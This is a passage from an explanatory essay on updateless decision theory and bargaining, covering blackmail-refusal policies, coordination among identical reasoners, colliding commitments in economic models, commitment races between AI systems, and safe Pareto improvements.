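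An agent that follows updateless decision theory still uses evidence. In one of Dai's examples, an agent predicts the colour of each ball drawn from an urn that starts with five red and five white. The policy with the best average score is to state the share of red balls among those left. So if the first ball is red, the agent puts the chance of another at 4/9, as it would if it had updated. Updating and updateless reasoning give different answers only when what an agent would do in one situation affects what happens in another, usually because somebody has predicted it.

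The standard example is counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov introduced on LessWrong in March 2009. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads he asks the agent for $100, and on tails he pays $10,000 if he predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. A policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average, but an agent that has seen heads gains nothing by paying. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* notes that the two most common decision theories refuse at that point, although an agent following either of them would have seen the value of agreeing beforehand. (Causal decision theory counts only what an act brings about, and evidential decision theory also counts what the act is a sign of.)

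Dai's first version of UDT chose the best output for the observation at hand and assumed that the best policy would result. He later found a case in which two copies of an agent had to give different answers, and switched to comparing whole policies. The change matters for the five-member pact, which needs three resisters. Suppose the members are identical programs, and each learns only that it is A, B, C, D or E. If each program considers only its own action, it has to guess what the other four will do, and if they all expect nobody to resist, nobody does. Programs that compare whole policies can all settle on "resist if you are A, B or C", provided they break ties in the same way.

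Neither version includes a method for working out *M*. Dai called it a "mathematical intuition" and treated it as an open problem. The agent's decisions depend heavily on *M*, because *M* contains all the agent's beliefs about who can predict the agent and whose choices will match its own.

### When refusing is the better policy

Suppose a blackmailer demands an amount *d* and threatens a larger harm *h*. Once he has made the threat, a victim who expects him to carry it out loses *d* by paying and *h* by refusing. If she considers only that choice, she pays, which gives anyone who can foresee this a reason to threaten her.

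An updateless agent asks which policy would have been better before any threat arrived. Suppose a share *q* of possible threateners will threaten anybody and carry out the threat if they aren't paid. The others are opportunists, who threaten only people they know would pay. An agent with a policy of paying receives a threat from every one of them and loses *d* each time. An agent with a policy of refusing hears only from the share *q*, and loses *h* to each of those, or *qh* on average. Refusing is therefore the better policy if:

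*qh* < *d*

If the demand is 100 and the harm is 1,000, refusing is better when *q* is below 10%. At 5%, a refuser loses 50 on average, while a payer loses 100.

The policy is hardest to follow when a threat arrives anyway. The refuser can then infer that she has met one of the 5%, since an opportunist would have left her alone. She will lose 1,000 if she refuses and 100 if she pays, and refusing can't deter a man who has already made his threat. UDT still requires her to refuse, because the policy spares her from the other 95% and she had counted the possible loss of 1,000 in advance.

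The opportunists also have to read her correctly. Suppose *q* is 5%, and opportunists mistake refusers for payers, and payers for refusers, 5% of the time. When they wrongly threaten a refuser, they carry out the threat. A refuser then suffers the harm in 9.75% of encounters and loses 97.50 on average. A payer loses only 95.25 on average, because a few opportunists mistake her for a refuser and don't threaten her. With these numbers, a 5% misreading rate is enough to make paying the better policy.

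If she could recognise the stubborn threateners, it would seem best to pay only them, which would cost her 5 on average. But then opportunists could profit by making themselves stubborn, and once they all had, she would be paying 100 every time again. A reader of a LessWrong post on blackmail suggested paying only those who would threaten even a committed refuser, and excluding anyone who had become like that to exploit the exception. To do this, she would need to know each blackmailer's history as well as his intentions. If she can't, refusing everyone may be the best she can do. The calculation holds only if her policy doesn't change *q*.

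### Who commits first

Stuart Armstrong's post *The Blackmail Equation* presents a model that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had explained at a workshop. In the model, a baron threatens to reveal his affair with a countess unless she pays him. The baron's payoff comes first in each cell of the payoff table.

| | Countess pays | Countess doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|
| **Baron reveals the affair** | −90, −110 | −100, −100 |
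| **Baron keeps silent** | 10, −10 | 0, 0 |

Revealing the affair hurts the baron as much as it hurts her, so he would never want to do it. But he can commit to one of four rules for reacting to what she does. If he always kept silent, always revealed the affair, or revealed it only if she paid, she would do best not to pay. If he revealed it only when she didn't pay, she would lose 10 by paying and 100 by refusing, so she would pay. Only this last rule earns him anything, and he loses nothing by it as long as she gives in, so he adopts it.

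The baron wins because he works out how the countess would respond to each of his possible rules, while she accepts his rule as fixed and makes the best of it. Armstrong reports that Yudkowsky calls the baron's position a "superior epistemic vantage", and explains that two agents can't hold it over each other. But a third party may hold it over the baron. The countess's brother could commit to shooting the baron if he blackmails her or reveals the affair, and to leaving him alone otherwise. In a mutual-support pact, every member would have a similar protector.

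Readers disagreed about whether the countess could protect herself. One asked why she couldn't have committed earlier to ignoring blackmail. Another answered that whoever commits first wins, so if the baron has already bound himself, her commitment only ensures that he reveals the affair. A third said that "first" meant nothing here, because a program's code already determines what it will do in every situation and no commitment is added at a particular moment. An agent can only discover its own policy and show it to others. Another reader called this "free precommitment" and argued that an agent should do whatever it wishes it had bound itself earlier to do, and that a baron who can read this in the agent's code won't bother to threaten it.

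Part of the disagreement was about what "committed" means. If a person considers a plan at ten o'clock and adopts it at half past, she wasn't committed before then in the everyday sense. But her nature at ten, together with what happened to her, already determined what she would do at eleven. The readers nearly agreed that timing matters for a specific promise, such as "I won't pay this baron", but not for a general policy in place before the parties know of each other.

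Even when agents follow general policies, the outcome can depend on who learns what. If the baron can read the countess's code and sees that she will yield to any commitment she observes, he wins by showing her one, but he gains nothing by committing if her code makes her refuse regardless. The baron's own code, however, may make him blackmail everyone he meets, including people who never give in. Pointing out that both policies existed all along doesn't resolve the conflict, because neither side gives way and each loses 100.

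### A single refuser in a crowd

An agent can benefit from refusing alone when she faces one blackmailer who can read her, but an investor facing the two-tier offer can't. If 99 of the investors sell to the raider, an updateless investor who refuses is left with shares worth $90 each, when she could have sold them for an average of $97.50. She has no better policy than selling, because the others would sell regardless of what she did.

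The result changes if all 100 know that they reason alike, because each can then treat her own decision as settling everyone's. Refusing brings $101 a share instead of $97.50, so they all refuse, without a contract or a penalty. They are protected because they reason alike and know it, and UDT alone ensures neither condition.

The investors don't have to be certain that they all reason alike. Suppose an investor puts the chance that the other 99 reason exactly as she does at *p*, and thinks that otherwise they will all sell. Selling brings her $97.50 a share either way. Refusing brings $101 with probability *p* and $90 otherwise, so she should refuse if *p* is above about 68%. A hundred identical investors who each put the chance at 60% would all sell.

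Refusing to sell can be the better choice even if only half the investors reason alike. Suppose 50 investors know that they think the same way, and the other 50 are certain to sell. If the first 50 refuse, the raider gets exactly 500 shares and fails to win control. The rival's offer lapses, but those who refused still have shares worth $100, compared with the $97.50 they would have had by selling. The 50 sellers do better, with $105 a share. If only 49 investors reason alike and refuse, the raider wins and those 49 get $90 a share.

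Investors who compare whole policies can do even better than if they all refused to sell. Suppose each holds a number from 1 to 100, and they all follow the policy "sell if your number is odd". The raider buys 500 shares at $105 but the takeover fails, leaving the other 500 worth $100. Before learning her number, each investor therefore expects an average of $102.50 a share. An investor who learns that her number is even could make $47 more by selling if everyone else kept to the policy. An updateless investor still doesn't sell, because she chose the policy before she knew her number.

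Blackmail also becomes a group problem when the threatener can't tell the members apart. Suppose an opportunist demands 100 from one of five members chosen at random, and making the threat costs him 30, ignoring the cost of carrying it out. If one member would refuse and four would pay, he expects to collect 80, so he makes the threat. The refuser is threatened as often as anyone else, and each time she loses 1,000 when he carries out the threat, instead of the 100 she could have paid. The threats stop only when at least four of the five would refuse, because he then expects to collect at most 20, which is less than the threat costs him. A policy of refusing therefore protects a member only if the threatener can see that she has it, or if enough of the others have it too.

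People can't assume that agents built by different designers will reason alike, even if all of them are updateless. In a comment under *Towards a New Decision Theory*, one reader imagined two people who each design an AI to play a single Prisoner's Dilemma against the other's, with neither program visible to the other side. If the designers would themselves defect, they have every reason to make their programs defect, even if that means adding an exception to the decision theory. The reader found this troubling, because a good theory shouldn't need exceptions. Sharing a theory is therefore not enough for a group, because members also have to know that the others are running it without such an exception.

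### An algorithm for sharing the gains

If the players can read one another's programs, they can check. *Freaky Fairness*, another LessWrong post, offered an algorithm for games with any number of players who can pay each other. The algorithm first works out the security value of each possible group of players, which is the payoff the group could guarantee itself whatever everyone else did. It then sorts the other players into friends, whose programs are exact copies of it, and enemies.

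If there are no enemies, the players choose the actions that produce the largest total payoff and divide it by the Shapley value. Each player gets what he would add to the group, averaged over every order in which the players might join. If there is even one enemy, the friends do whatever holds the enemies down to their security value. When a reader asked what the friends would gain by this, the reply was that the game is played only once, so they can't punish anyone later. Everyone running the algorithm is therefore an equilibrium only if defecting hurts a player immediately.

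The post claimed to prove that no coalition could profit by deviating. A second post, *Freaky unfairness*, refuted this with a three-player game. Each player nominates somebody, and anyone with at least two nominations wins $300. If all three run the algorithm, they pick a winner and share the money, $100 each. A player who deviates alone gets nothing, because the other two nominate one of themselves. But if two deviate together, they can take $150 each, and the third can't stop them.

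No other method of sharing would help, because some pair could do better by itself whatever the division, as when Ann, Ben and Carl divided $90 by majority vote. The algorithm can withstand coalitions only in games whose core isn't empty, and even there the players may have to replace the Shapley value with a division in the core. The first post's writer accepted this correction. The weaker result that everyone running the algorithm is an ordinary Nash equilibrium still holds, because no player gains by deviating alone.

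The two-tier offer does have a core. The investors' largest total is $102,500, which they reach by selling the raider exactly half the shares. Divided equally, that gives each investor $1,025. A group of 50 acting alone could be sure of only $1,000 each, and even a group of 99 couldn't be sure of more than about $1,024.75 each. If all the investors ran exact copies of the algorithm and could pay each other afterwards, it would therefore protect them against breakaway groups as well as individual defectors.

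*Freaky Fairness* predicts that without such payments, a game will have several efficient equilibria and no clear way to choose between them. Readers thought that reading each other's code would achieve much the same things as merging, in which the players jointly build one new program, watch each other do it, and hand over everything they control. If so, agents that can read each other's code escape the difficulties of a group mostly by becoming something like a single agent, after agreeing on what that agent should want.

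### When updateless agents believe different things

Even if everyone is updateless and knows that the others are too, they may still fail to coordinate, because each party's best policy depends on its prior and their priors can differ.

For example, by the earlier formula, the countess should refuse all blackmail if she thinks fewer than 10% of barons would carry out their threats regardless of her policy. The baron can reason similarly about countesses. Suppose a share *r* of them refuse no matter what, and the rest pay once they see that he has bound himself. If he commits to blackmailing everyone, he gains 10 from each payer and loses 100 with each refuser, so he profits if *r* is below about 9%. If each thinks that only 5% of the other side is stubborn, the countess adopts refusal and the baron adopts blackmail. He reveals the affair and they both lose 100, although each chose the best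 policy by their own prior. If every baron and countess reasons like this, both estimates of 5% are far too low.

It might seem that the countess should learn more about the baron before settling on a policy. But if she will pay once she has good evidence that he is stubborn, he has a reason to become stubborn and supply the evidence. Making her conduct depend on what she learns lets her avoid needless fights, but it also gives him a means of controlling her. Critics of UDT consider this a basic trade-off. No rule tells every agent which facts it should respond to, so each has to decide that from its prior, perhaps when it still knows very little. An agent that settles its policy after a few seconds' thought may be stuck with a foolish one. (If both sides see an advantage in settling early, the result is a commitment race.)

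Defenders answer that this misdescribes the theory. An updateless agent has no reason to avoid information, since it can always react to what it learns in the way its earlier self would have wanted. Critics accept this but say that an earlier self with a poor prior may have ruled out the very responses to new facts that would have prevented a fight.

One proposed compromise is for an agent to update on the results of its own calculations but not on its observations. It could then think as long as it liked about what the other side would do without losing anything by its own standards. However, it would give up some possible gains and would still be vulnerable to agents that fixed their policies before thinking. It isn't clear whether an agent that relies entirely on its prior would last longer than one that always adapts, since the first risks ruinous fights and the second avoids them but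 loses out to anyone who exploits it.

More intelligence can help agents find an agreement that suits everybody, and some people who work on AI expect very capable systems to avoid these problems for that reason. But it also makes an agent better at finding ways to take a larger share. Improving at Go makes it easier to beat an ordinary opponent but not a copy of oneself, and bargaining between equally capable agents may be more like playing a copy. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni expects that smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict. However, he finds the arguments people give for this unconvincing and overconfident, and thinks they lead people to undervalue technical work on preventing such conflict.

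The argument from shared reasoning can fail because a bargainer may never have consulted a decision theory, or may treat it as only one influence among many. A bargainer may also have an incentive to reason differently from the other side. If it is confident that the other party will give way, it gains by making a high demand and ensuring that the two decisions don't match. An agent could insist on fair terms and hope that others will see this and ask for no more. But an agent that insists on unfair terms can hope for the same, and the form of the argument doesn't favour the fair one. Correlated reasoning therefore protects the investors, who all want the same outcome, better than it protects the countess, because the baron threatening her gains by differing from her.

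### Is it rational to keep a costly resolution?

Some philosophers reject UDT for a more basic reason. They accept that being someone who refuses blackmail can be an advantage, but deny that this makes it rational to refuse once the threat has come. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz discusses a later relative of UDT by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In one of their cases, a person sees two transparent boxes. One contains $1,000, and the other contains $1 million if a predictor expected her to leave the $1,000 behind. Whatever she sees, she gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes, so Schwarz thinks it is rational to take both. He agrees that people who take one box usually end up richer. As he describes it, the new theory measures the rationality of a pattern of behaviour by how good the pattern is for the agent, which he thinks is a mistake.

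The drawbacks are clearest in an extreme case adapted from the philosopher Will MacAskill and described in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*. A person must take one of two transparent boxes. The right-hand box will cover her home in glitter, which takes hours to clean up. The left-hand box is empty if a long-dead predictor expected her to take it, and otherwise contains a bomb that will burn her to death. The predictor was wrong only once in a trillion trillion times. For someone who accepts tiny risks to save a few hours, the best policy is to take the left-hand box, since it will almost certainly be empty. But in this case she can see the bomb in the left-hand box, and the theory implies that she should take it anyway and die.

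The post's answer is that UDT and its relatives are better understood as theories of commitment than of choice. Nearly everyone agrees that it would be good to be bound in advance to refuse a blackmailer who can predict us. The post therefore suggests making one general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been good to be bound to do. Someone who has made it isn't claiming that the bomb is a good choice, only that she is loyal to her earlier self, much as a person gets up early because she resolved to the night before. The theorist's task is then to work out which situations the commitment covers. (The post's author presents this as a way to make the theory easier to accept and prefers the original version.)

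The two readings differ on what a person should do if she has never made such a commitment. If UDT is a theory of choice, she should refuse the blackmailer anyway, because refusing was always the best policy. If it is a theory of commitment, she has no reason to refuse this time, though she does have a reason to commit before the next threat. A group whose members accept the second reading still needs a time for them to commit and some way to tell who has.

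Gauthier's argument for constrained maximisation depended on a similar step, from the claim that a disposition is rational to have to the claim that acting on it is rational. The philosopher Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle casts doubt on that step. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that would make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. You don't have to drink it to keep the money. By the afternoon the money will be yours or not, and you will have no reason to drink. Since you know this tonight, Kavka doubted that you could form the intention at all. If he was right, people can't adopt a policy that is harmful to carry out just because they would benefit from having it, and they need bonds or some other device after all.

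Defenders of resolute choice, the view that it can be rational to carry out a plan even when departing from it has become better, reply that people do form and keep such intentions. They also find it odd that a theory of rational choice should make its followers want to stop following it. An agent that reasons from moment to moment would rewrite itself to refuse blackmail if it could, whereas an updateless agent has no need to. Critics answer that the benefit of having a disposition does not show that acting on it is rational, just as the belief that two and two make five would be false even if a tyrant spared only the people who held it.

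Gauthier later proposed a narrower test, under which it is rational to carry out a plan if doing so leaves you better off than if you had never adopted it. A hitchhiker dying in the desert passes this test if a driver rescues him because she can tell that he will pay her $1,000 in town. When he pays, he is $1,000 poorer but alive. The toxin drinker passes too, since a million dollars is worth a day's illness. But someone with a policy of refusing blackmail fails the test when she meets a stubborn threatener. If she refuses, she will lose 1,000, and without the policy she would have lost only 100, so by Gauthier's test she should pay him.

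A defender of UDT can answer that this exception destroys the policy. By the time a threat arrives, the policy of refusing has already failed to prevent it, so a person who applies the test at that point will pay every blackmailer willing to follow through. An opportunist who can predict this only has to commit himself to following through before he threatens her. The policy deters such people only if she would refuse even after it had failed to prevent a threat. It is still disputed whether refusing at that point is rational, but an opportunist only needs to know whether she would refuse.

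## When commitments collide

The countess and the baron both lose if each has already committed to holding firm. The same can happen without threats when two people are dividing money. Suppose they have $100 to divide and get nothing if their claims total more than that. If one has visibly bound herself to take no less than $60, the other does best to accept $40. But if he has also bound himself to take no less than $60, neither can give way and both get nothing.

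### Why both sides ask for too much

Bargainers could avoid colliding commitments by committing to half each, but they often have a reason not to. The economist Vincent Crawford formalised the problem in 1982. Miettinen and Vanberg (2025), in *Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining*, describe his model as a bargain between two parties who can make commitments in advance and may later revoke them. If commitments are unlikely enough to hold, the only equilibrium is for both parties to make aggressive, incompatible demands.

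A commitment may fail because its justification no longer holds. For example, a government might promise its voters that it will cut emissions only in proportion to what the country emits per person. New measurements could then show that the country emits more than previously thought, which gives its negotiators an excuse to offer larger cuts. Miettinen and Vanberg call such an escape a loophole.

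To see the temptation, suppose that each bargainer's attempt to commit holds 40% of the time, independently of the other's. If only one commitment holds, that bargainer gets her full demand. If both fail, the bargainers split the money equally. If both hold and the demands add up to more than the money available, they get nothing. The table shows their average payoffs in dollars.

| | He tries for $50 | He tries for $100 |
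|---|---|---|
| **She tries for $50** | 50, 50 | 30, 54 |
| **She tries for $100** | 54, 30 | 42, 42 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each bargainer does better by trying for everything, hoping the other's commitment will fail, and they deadlock 16% of the time. If commitments held more than half the time, two bargainers who each tried for $50 would have no reason to ask for more.

Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008) found that conflict becomes much more likely if committing costs even a little. Suppose committing costs $1, commitments never fail, and two bargainers who stay flexible get $50 each. Pei (2025) explains in *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* that committing to $50 or less is then pointless, because a bargainer does better by staying flexible and saving the dollar.

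Once both sides have ruled out such modest commitments, it is also a mistake to commit to, say, $80. A bargainer does better by committing to $100 four times in five and staying flexible otherwise. Against a flexible opponent, she then averages $89.20 instead of $79. Against an opponent who has committed to more than half, she can't get $80 anyway, and she saves the $1 cost of committing when she stays flexible. The same argument rules out every demand between $50 and $100, so each side either demands everything or stays flexible.

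| | He stays flexible | He commits to $100 |
|---|---|---|
| **She stays flexible** | 50, 50 | 0, 99 |
| **She commits to $100** | 99, 0 | −1, −1 |

This is close to Myerson's game in which two people claim the same asset. In two of its equilibria, one side takes everything. In the third, each side commits 98% of the time, so they clash 96% of the time and each has an expected payoff of only $1.

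The two peaceful equilibria disappear if commitments sometimes fail. Suppose each commitment holds 90% of the time. If he tries for everything, she gets $5 on average by staying flexible and $8.50 by trying for everything too. Trying pays more because his commitment may fail while hers holds. She also does better by trying for everything if he stays flexible. So both try for everything, and they clash the 81% of the time that both commitments hold.

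### Letting the parties back down at a price

In these examples, a commitment that holds can't be undone. Dutta (2023), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, lets each side back down. Two bargainers announce their demands at the same time. If the demands are incompatible, each side decides whether to stick to its own or accept what the other's demand leaves. A side that concedes also suffers a penalty, which grows with the amount conceded. If neither concedes, they make new demands in the next round, when the money is worth less to them. The penalty might be anger from voters, punishment from an employer, or a loss of face.

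A very unequal division can't last under these rules. Suppose one side expects $100 and the other nothing, waiting a round costs a side 10% of its share, and backing down costs $2 for every dollar conceded. If the second side demands $1, conceding would cost the first side $3 in total, the $1 itself plus $2 for backing down, while holding out for a round would cost it about $10. The second side can't retreat, because it would get nothing and still have to pay for backing down.

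Dutta found that familiar bargainers agree at once. By "familiar" he means that they never follow a plan if both prefer another one that they would follow if the same situation arose later. The side that would pay more for backing down gets more, and so does the more patient side. If the two sides are equally patient and backing down costs them $2 and $1 per dollar conceded, the first side gets between $50 and $75. If it costs them $20 and $10, the first side gets between $64.50 and $67.70. As both costs rise further in the same proportion, the first side's share approaches two thirds.

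High costs of conceding can be wasteful when bargainers don't know each other well. They may start with extreme demands and soften them over time. By Dutta's formula, if each pays $2 per dollar conceded and loses 10% of the value per round, they can delay agreement for up to six rounds, which reduces the value of an equal split from $50 each to about $27. At $10 per dollar conceded, they can delay for up to seventeen rounds, which reduces it to about $8.

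In his model, a side is penalized for giving in openly but not for making a lower demand in the next round. He defends this assumption with Canada's negotiations with the United States over Arctic waters between 1985 and 1988. Canada's public claim to sovereignty left its negotiators little room to compromise, but they could later sidestep the question without the same trouble at home. If voters had also punished them for sidestepping it, new rounds of talks would have been less useful.

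### When a concession becomes a precedent

Pei studied two parties who repeatedly divide something of the same value. In each period, a party either stays flexible or pays a small cost to commit to demanding at least half. If their commitments clash, they lose that period's value. If both stay flexible, they divide it as they did the last time they agreed, so a party that gives way once may set a precedent against itself. They would gain most in total by sharing equally, because each values an extra dollar less as its share grows.

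If the outcome of one period had no effect on the next precedent, nobody would commit to anything but the whole amount, as in Ellingsen and Miettinen's model. When each division sets the next precedent, there are equilibria in which patient parties commit to exactly half in almost every period, provided that committing costs them very little.

Each party pays to commit to half because a party that stays flexible while the other demands everything loses that period's share and almost everything afterwards. If neither ever demanded everything, both would stay flexible to save the cost of committing, so each must occasionally demand everything. Suppose each party values a share at its square root, committing costs 1% of the value of the whole, and a payoff next period is worth 99% of the same payoff now. Pei's equations then imply that each party commits to half about 97.6% of the time, stays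 flexible 2.4% of the time, and demands everything about once in 7,000 periods.

The result shows that fair commitments can sustain themselves, but not that parties will find this equilibrium. The parties also need to expect a long relationship, and two strangers in a crisis usually don't.

### When every member has a veto

Miettinen and Vanberg extended the theory to groups of three or more. Before each round, every member tries to commit to a minimum share, and each attempt holds with the same probability. A randomly chosen member then proposes a division. If too few accept, the commitments lapse and the members start again, but the money is worth less to them.

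Suppose Ann, Ben and Carl need a unanimous vote to divide $90, commitments hold 80% of the time, and each round of delay reduces the value by 10%. In one equilibrium, each tries to commit to about $61. They can agree only if at least two of the three commitments fail, which has a 10% chance in any round. They wait about ten rounds on average, and each expects a share worth about $16 instead of $30. If Ann asked for a little less, they would not agree any sooner. To make an agreement possible while one other commitment holds, she would have to settle for $14.50, which is what waiting is worth to her.

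They also have a peaceful equilibrium in which everyone commits to $30. If Ben's commitment fails, he will accept $27, since he would lose 10% by waiting, and the proposer can keep the other $3. Ann might ask for $33 in the hope of getting that $3 when somebody else proposes, but her higher demand blocks the agreement if nobody's commitment fails. She has reason to stay at $30 only if commitments hold at least 63% of the time. By the same calculation, a group of five needs commitments to hold 82% of the time, and a group of ten needs 92%.

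Miettinen and Vanberg found that under any rule short of unanimity, even one that requires all but one member to agree, no member commits to demanding more than waiting is worth to her, and the group agrees at once. The proposer can leave out whoever demands the most, so members undercut each other until their commitments no longer matter. But under majority rule, the proposer among our three would take $63, give $27 to one of the others and leave the third with nothing.

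The European Union and NATO make some decisions unanimously. Miettinen and Vanberg mention the Turkish president's public stance on Finland's and Sweden's applications to join NATO, which observers took as an attempt to win concessions from other members. A mutual-support pact that requires every signature also lets one member hold out for concessions. Dropping the requirement would prevent this, but majority rule let the developer win for three cents. Members have to judge whether each other's demands or an outsider's bribes are the greater threat. The model doesn't help with that choice, because it leaves out any harm an agreement does beyond the division of the money.

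### Racing to commit

The bargainers in these models make commitments at a set time. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) considered what happens if they can choose how early to commit. He was writing about AI systems that could bind themselves by changing their own code, but he began with any agent that chooses actions purely for their future consequences, regardless of what the other side did to create the situation. Such an agent will threaten others when it expects them to yield, and it will yield to a credible threat unless it cares enough about its reputation.

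When two such agents meet, the one that commits first has the advantage. The order depends on what each agent knows rather than on clock time. An agent that learns of the other's commitment before choosing its own will adapt to it, so learning about the other side can weaken its position. Each therefore wants to commit early, before it understands the situation, even though both would do better to wait and think. Kokotajlo calls this a commitment race. Adopting an updateless policy is like making many commitments at once, so it can also be a move in the race.

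Commitments can collide even if neither party wants to exploit anyone. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each commit to punishing anyone who demands more than a fair share, but they follow different theories of fairness. Suppose they have $100 to divide, and the second can't use more than $50. The Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two gains, gives each $50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each the same fraction of the most it could get, gives the first $67 and the second $33. If each has committed to the theory that favours it, their claims add up to $117, and each punishes the other for demanding more than a fair share.

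One objection is that serious threats and damaging fights are fairly rare among people. Kokotajlo answered that people can't easily make devastating commitments that last a lifetime, whereas an AI system might only need to change its code. He mentioned a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and who luckily couldn't bind herself to do it. He was not certain that commitment races would be a big problem.

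Yudkowsky objected that only foolish agents would get caught in such a race. A capable agent would respond to an early commitment in a way that made it unprofitable, so nobody would gain by hurrying. Kokotajlo had defined the agents in his argument narrowly, and he agreed that truly rational ones would probably handle these situations better than people do. He worried that people might build AI systems that weren't rational in this sense, or that had learned to bargain from humans and were no better at it. Other critics doubted that Yudkowsky's answer worked even for capable agents, because each side has the same reason to hold firm, as with the countess and the baron.

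### Giving in only part of the time

Yudkowsky proposes accepting an unfair demand with a probability just low enough that the person making it does worse on average than he would by being fair. Suppose two people can share $10 if they agree on a split, and $5 each would be fair. If one insists on $6, the other accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The first then gets slightly less than $5 on average, so he would have done better to ask for $5.

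In general, let *A* be what the aggressor gets if the victim gives in, *C* what he gets if she refuses, and *F* what he would get from a fair agreement. If she gives in with probability *p*, aggression doesn't pay as long as *pA* + (1 − *p*)*C* is less than *F*. This gives:

*p* < (*F* − *C*)/(*A* − *C*)

In a game of Chicken where each driver gains 5 by winning and loses 100 in a crash, and the fair value is 2, the limit on the probability of swerving is 102/105, or just over 97%. If a driver swerves with probability 97%, the aggressor gets 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85 on average, which is less than the 2 he would have got by settling.

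The policy loses much less than refusing every time, but it still loses something. If the fair value of 2 comes from tossing a coin to decide who swerves, the driver who swerves must get −1. The table compares three policies. It assumes that everyone takes advantage of a driver known to swerve every time, and that against the other two policies only a stubborn minority insist on winning while everyone else agrees to toss the coin.

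| Her policy | What an aggressor gets | What she gets against him | When it beats always swerving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always swerve | 5 | −1 | – |
| Swerve 97% of the time | 1.85 | −3.97 | If fewer than 50% are stubborn |
| Never swerve | −100 | −100 | If fewer than 3% are stubborn |

Giving in part of the time is therefore effective against a much more stubborn population than never giving in. But to set the right probability, she has to know the aggressor's payoffs. If winning were really worth 10 to him, he would get 6.70 on average from a driver who swerved 97% of the time, and aggression would be worthwhile.

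A bargainer also has to recognise an aggressor. A driver should always swerve for a boulder, because it isn't trying to influence anyone. Aggressors therefore have a reason to look like boulders. A company does this when it sends customers to an employee with no authority to negotiate. Defenders of the proposal answer that the bargainer should treat such an employee as she would treat the company, but this only works if she can tell who sent him.

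A second offer causes a different problem. Suppose somebody proposes to keep $9 of the $10, and the other person accepts 55% of the time. If she refuses, he offers an equal split, which she takes. He then gets $7.20 on average. To prevent this, she would have to turn down the equal split too, at least most of the time. But people sometimes improve an offer for honest reasons, such as learning that the goods are worth more, and she would lose some of those deals by refusing.

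People also disagree about what is fair. If two people each think they deserve $6 of the $10, he will demand $6 and she will think he deserves only $4. She accepts slightly less than two thirds of the time, so they waste over a third of the money on average. If both think they deserve $7, they waste more than half. Accepting some of the time is still better than certain conflict. In the example with the two theories of fairness, the second AI system could accept the first one's demand for $67 almost 75% of the time instead of always fighting.

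The calculation changes again if the aggressor confronts a whole group at once. Suppose he has the same payoffs as in Chicken, and each of the group's five members independently refuses 3% of the time.

| Refusals needed to start a fight | Chance of a fight | What the aggressor gets on average | Refusal rate each member would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 14% | −9.8 | 0.6% |
| Three | 0.03% | 4.97 | 16% |

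The five fight far more often than they need to if one refusal is enough to start a fight, but hardly ever if it takes three, which makes aggression worthwhile. The right-hand column shows the rate that would bring the group's overall risk of a fight back to 3%.

A public lottery is simpler, since one draw decides whether all five members refuse together, with a 3% chance that they do. The members still have to bind themselves to the result, because if the result is to refuse, they would all prefer to give way. If the aggressor instead makes a separate demand of each member, with a separate fight if she refuses, each can use the 97% policy by herself.

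### A delay before commitments bind

Another proposal is to give the parties time to discover that their commitments clash. Suppose two drivers, Alice and Bob, are heading for each other and must register any commitment in a public system. The system records the time of each commitment and enforces it later. The procedure has four steps:

1. Alice registers a commitment to drive straight on. A second later, before he has seen hers, Bob registers the same commitment. Neither commitment binds for one minute.
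2. Before their minute runs out, each submits a sealed decision to keep or cancel the commitment. Bob, who registered second, may make his decision depend on Alice's, but she may not make hers depend on his.
3. Bob's sealed decision is to cancel if Alice keeps her commitment. Alice decides to keep hers.
4. When the minute is over for both, they open the decisions. Alice drives on and Bob swerves.

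The decisions have to stay secret until then, or Alice and Bob would race to show each other a final decision, just as they raced to commit. To prevent this, anyone who learns a decision early may cancel the commitment it concerns.

The delay prevents the crash, but Alice and Bob still race to register because the first to do so has an advantage. Another rule would let them improve on this result. Suppose winning is worth 10 to Alice, and swerving costs Bob 20 because he would hit a hedge and ruin his paintwork. Bob could offer that, if Alice stops, he will stop too, publicly concede that she has won, and pay her 1. She would get 11, and he would lose only 1 instead of 20. To accept safely, she must be able to make her cancellation depend on his later promise, which requires an exception to the rule in step 2.

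This works only if everyone uses the system and has a good reason not to commit elsewhere. If Bob can bind himself by throwing his steering wheel out of the window, the register won't help. Alice could also pay a trusted agent to seal and submit the decision she has announced in public, which would make her announcement credible too early. A driver who expects many such encounters may refuse to swerve even when he registered second, to build a reputation for ruthlessness. The delay is therefore most promising where a powerful institution or a shared computer network already controls how parties make commitments.

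### Making the conflict less costly

If the parties can't prevent a conflict, they may be able to make it less destructive. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the term "safe Pareto improvement" in 2021 for a change that leaves everyone at least as well off as they would have been without it, regardless of how the bargaining would have gone. The parties don't need to agree on who should win, or even on how likely each is to win, to accept such a change.

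Suppose two sponsors each send a driver to play Chicken for them. First, the sponsors work out how the drivers would behave without special instructions. Then they agree to pad the cars, so that a crash means a loss of 10 instead of 100. Finally, they tell the drivers to behave as if a crash still meant a loss of 100. The same driver wins as before, and if neither swerves, both sponsors lose less.

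The last step is essential. If the aggressive driver knows that he loses only 10 in a crash, and the other still swerves 97% of the time, insisting gets him 4.55 on average. This is more than the fair value of 2, so he has a reason to be aggressive when he would otherwise have settled. Each sponsor would also like to secretly tell her own driver the truth. So the sponsors must be able to verify each other's instructions, and the drivers must follow them.

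Programs that can read each other's code could meet these conditions. In 2024, Anthony DiGiovanni, Jesse Clifton and Nicolas Macé studied programs that first work out how they would bargain by default. If the result is bad for both, the programs switch to a better one, provided both allow renegotiation. The researchers showed that, under mild assumptions about what the players believe, each player prefers a program that allows renegotiation. Roughly, a player must not expect the other side to bargain harder because the player's program allows it.

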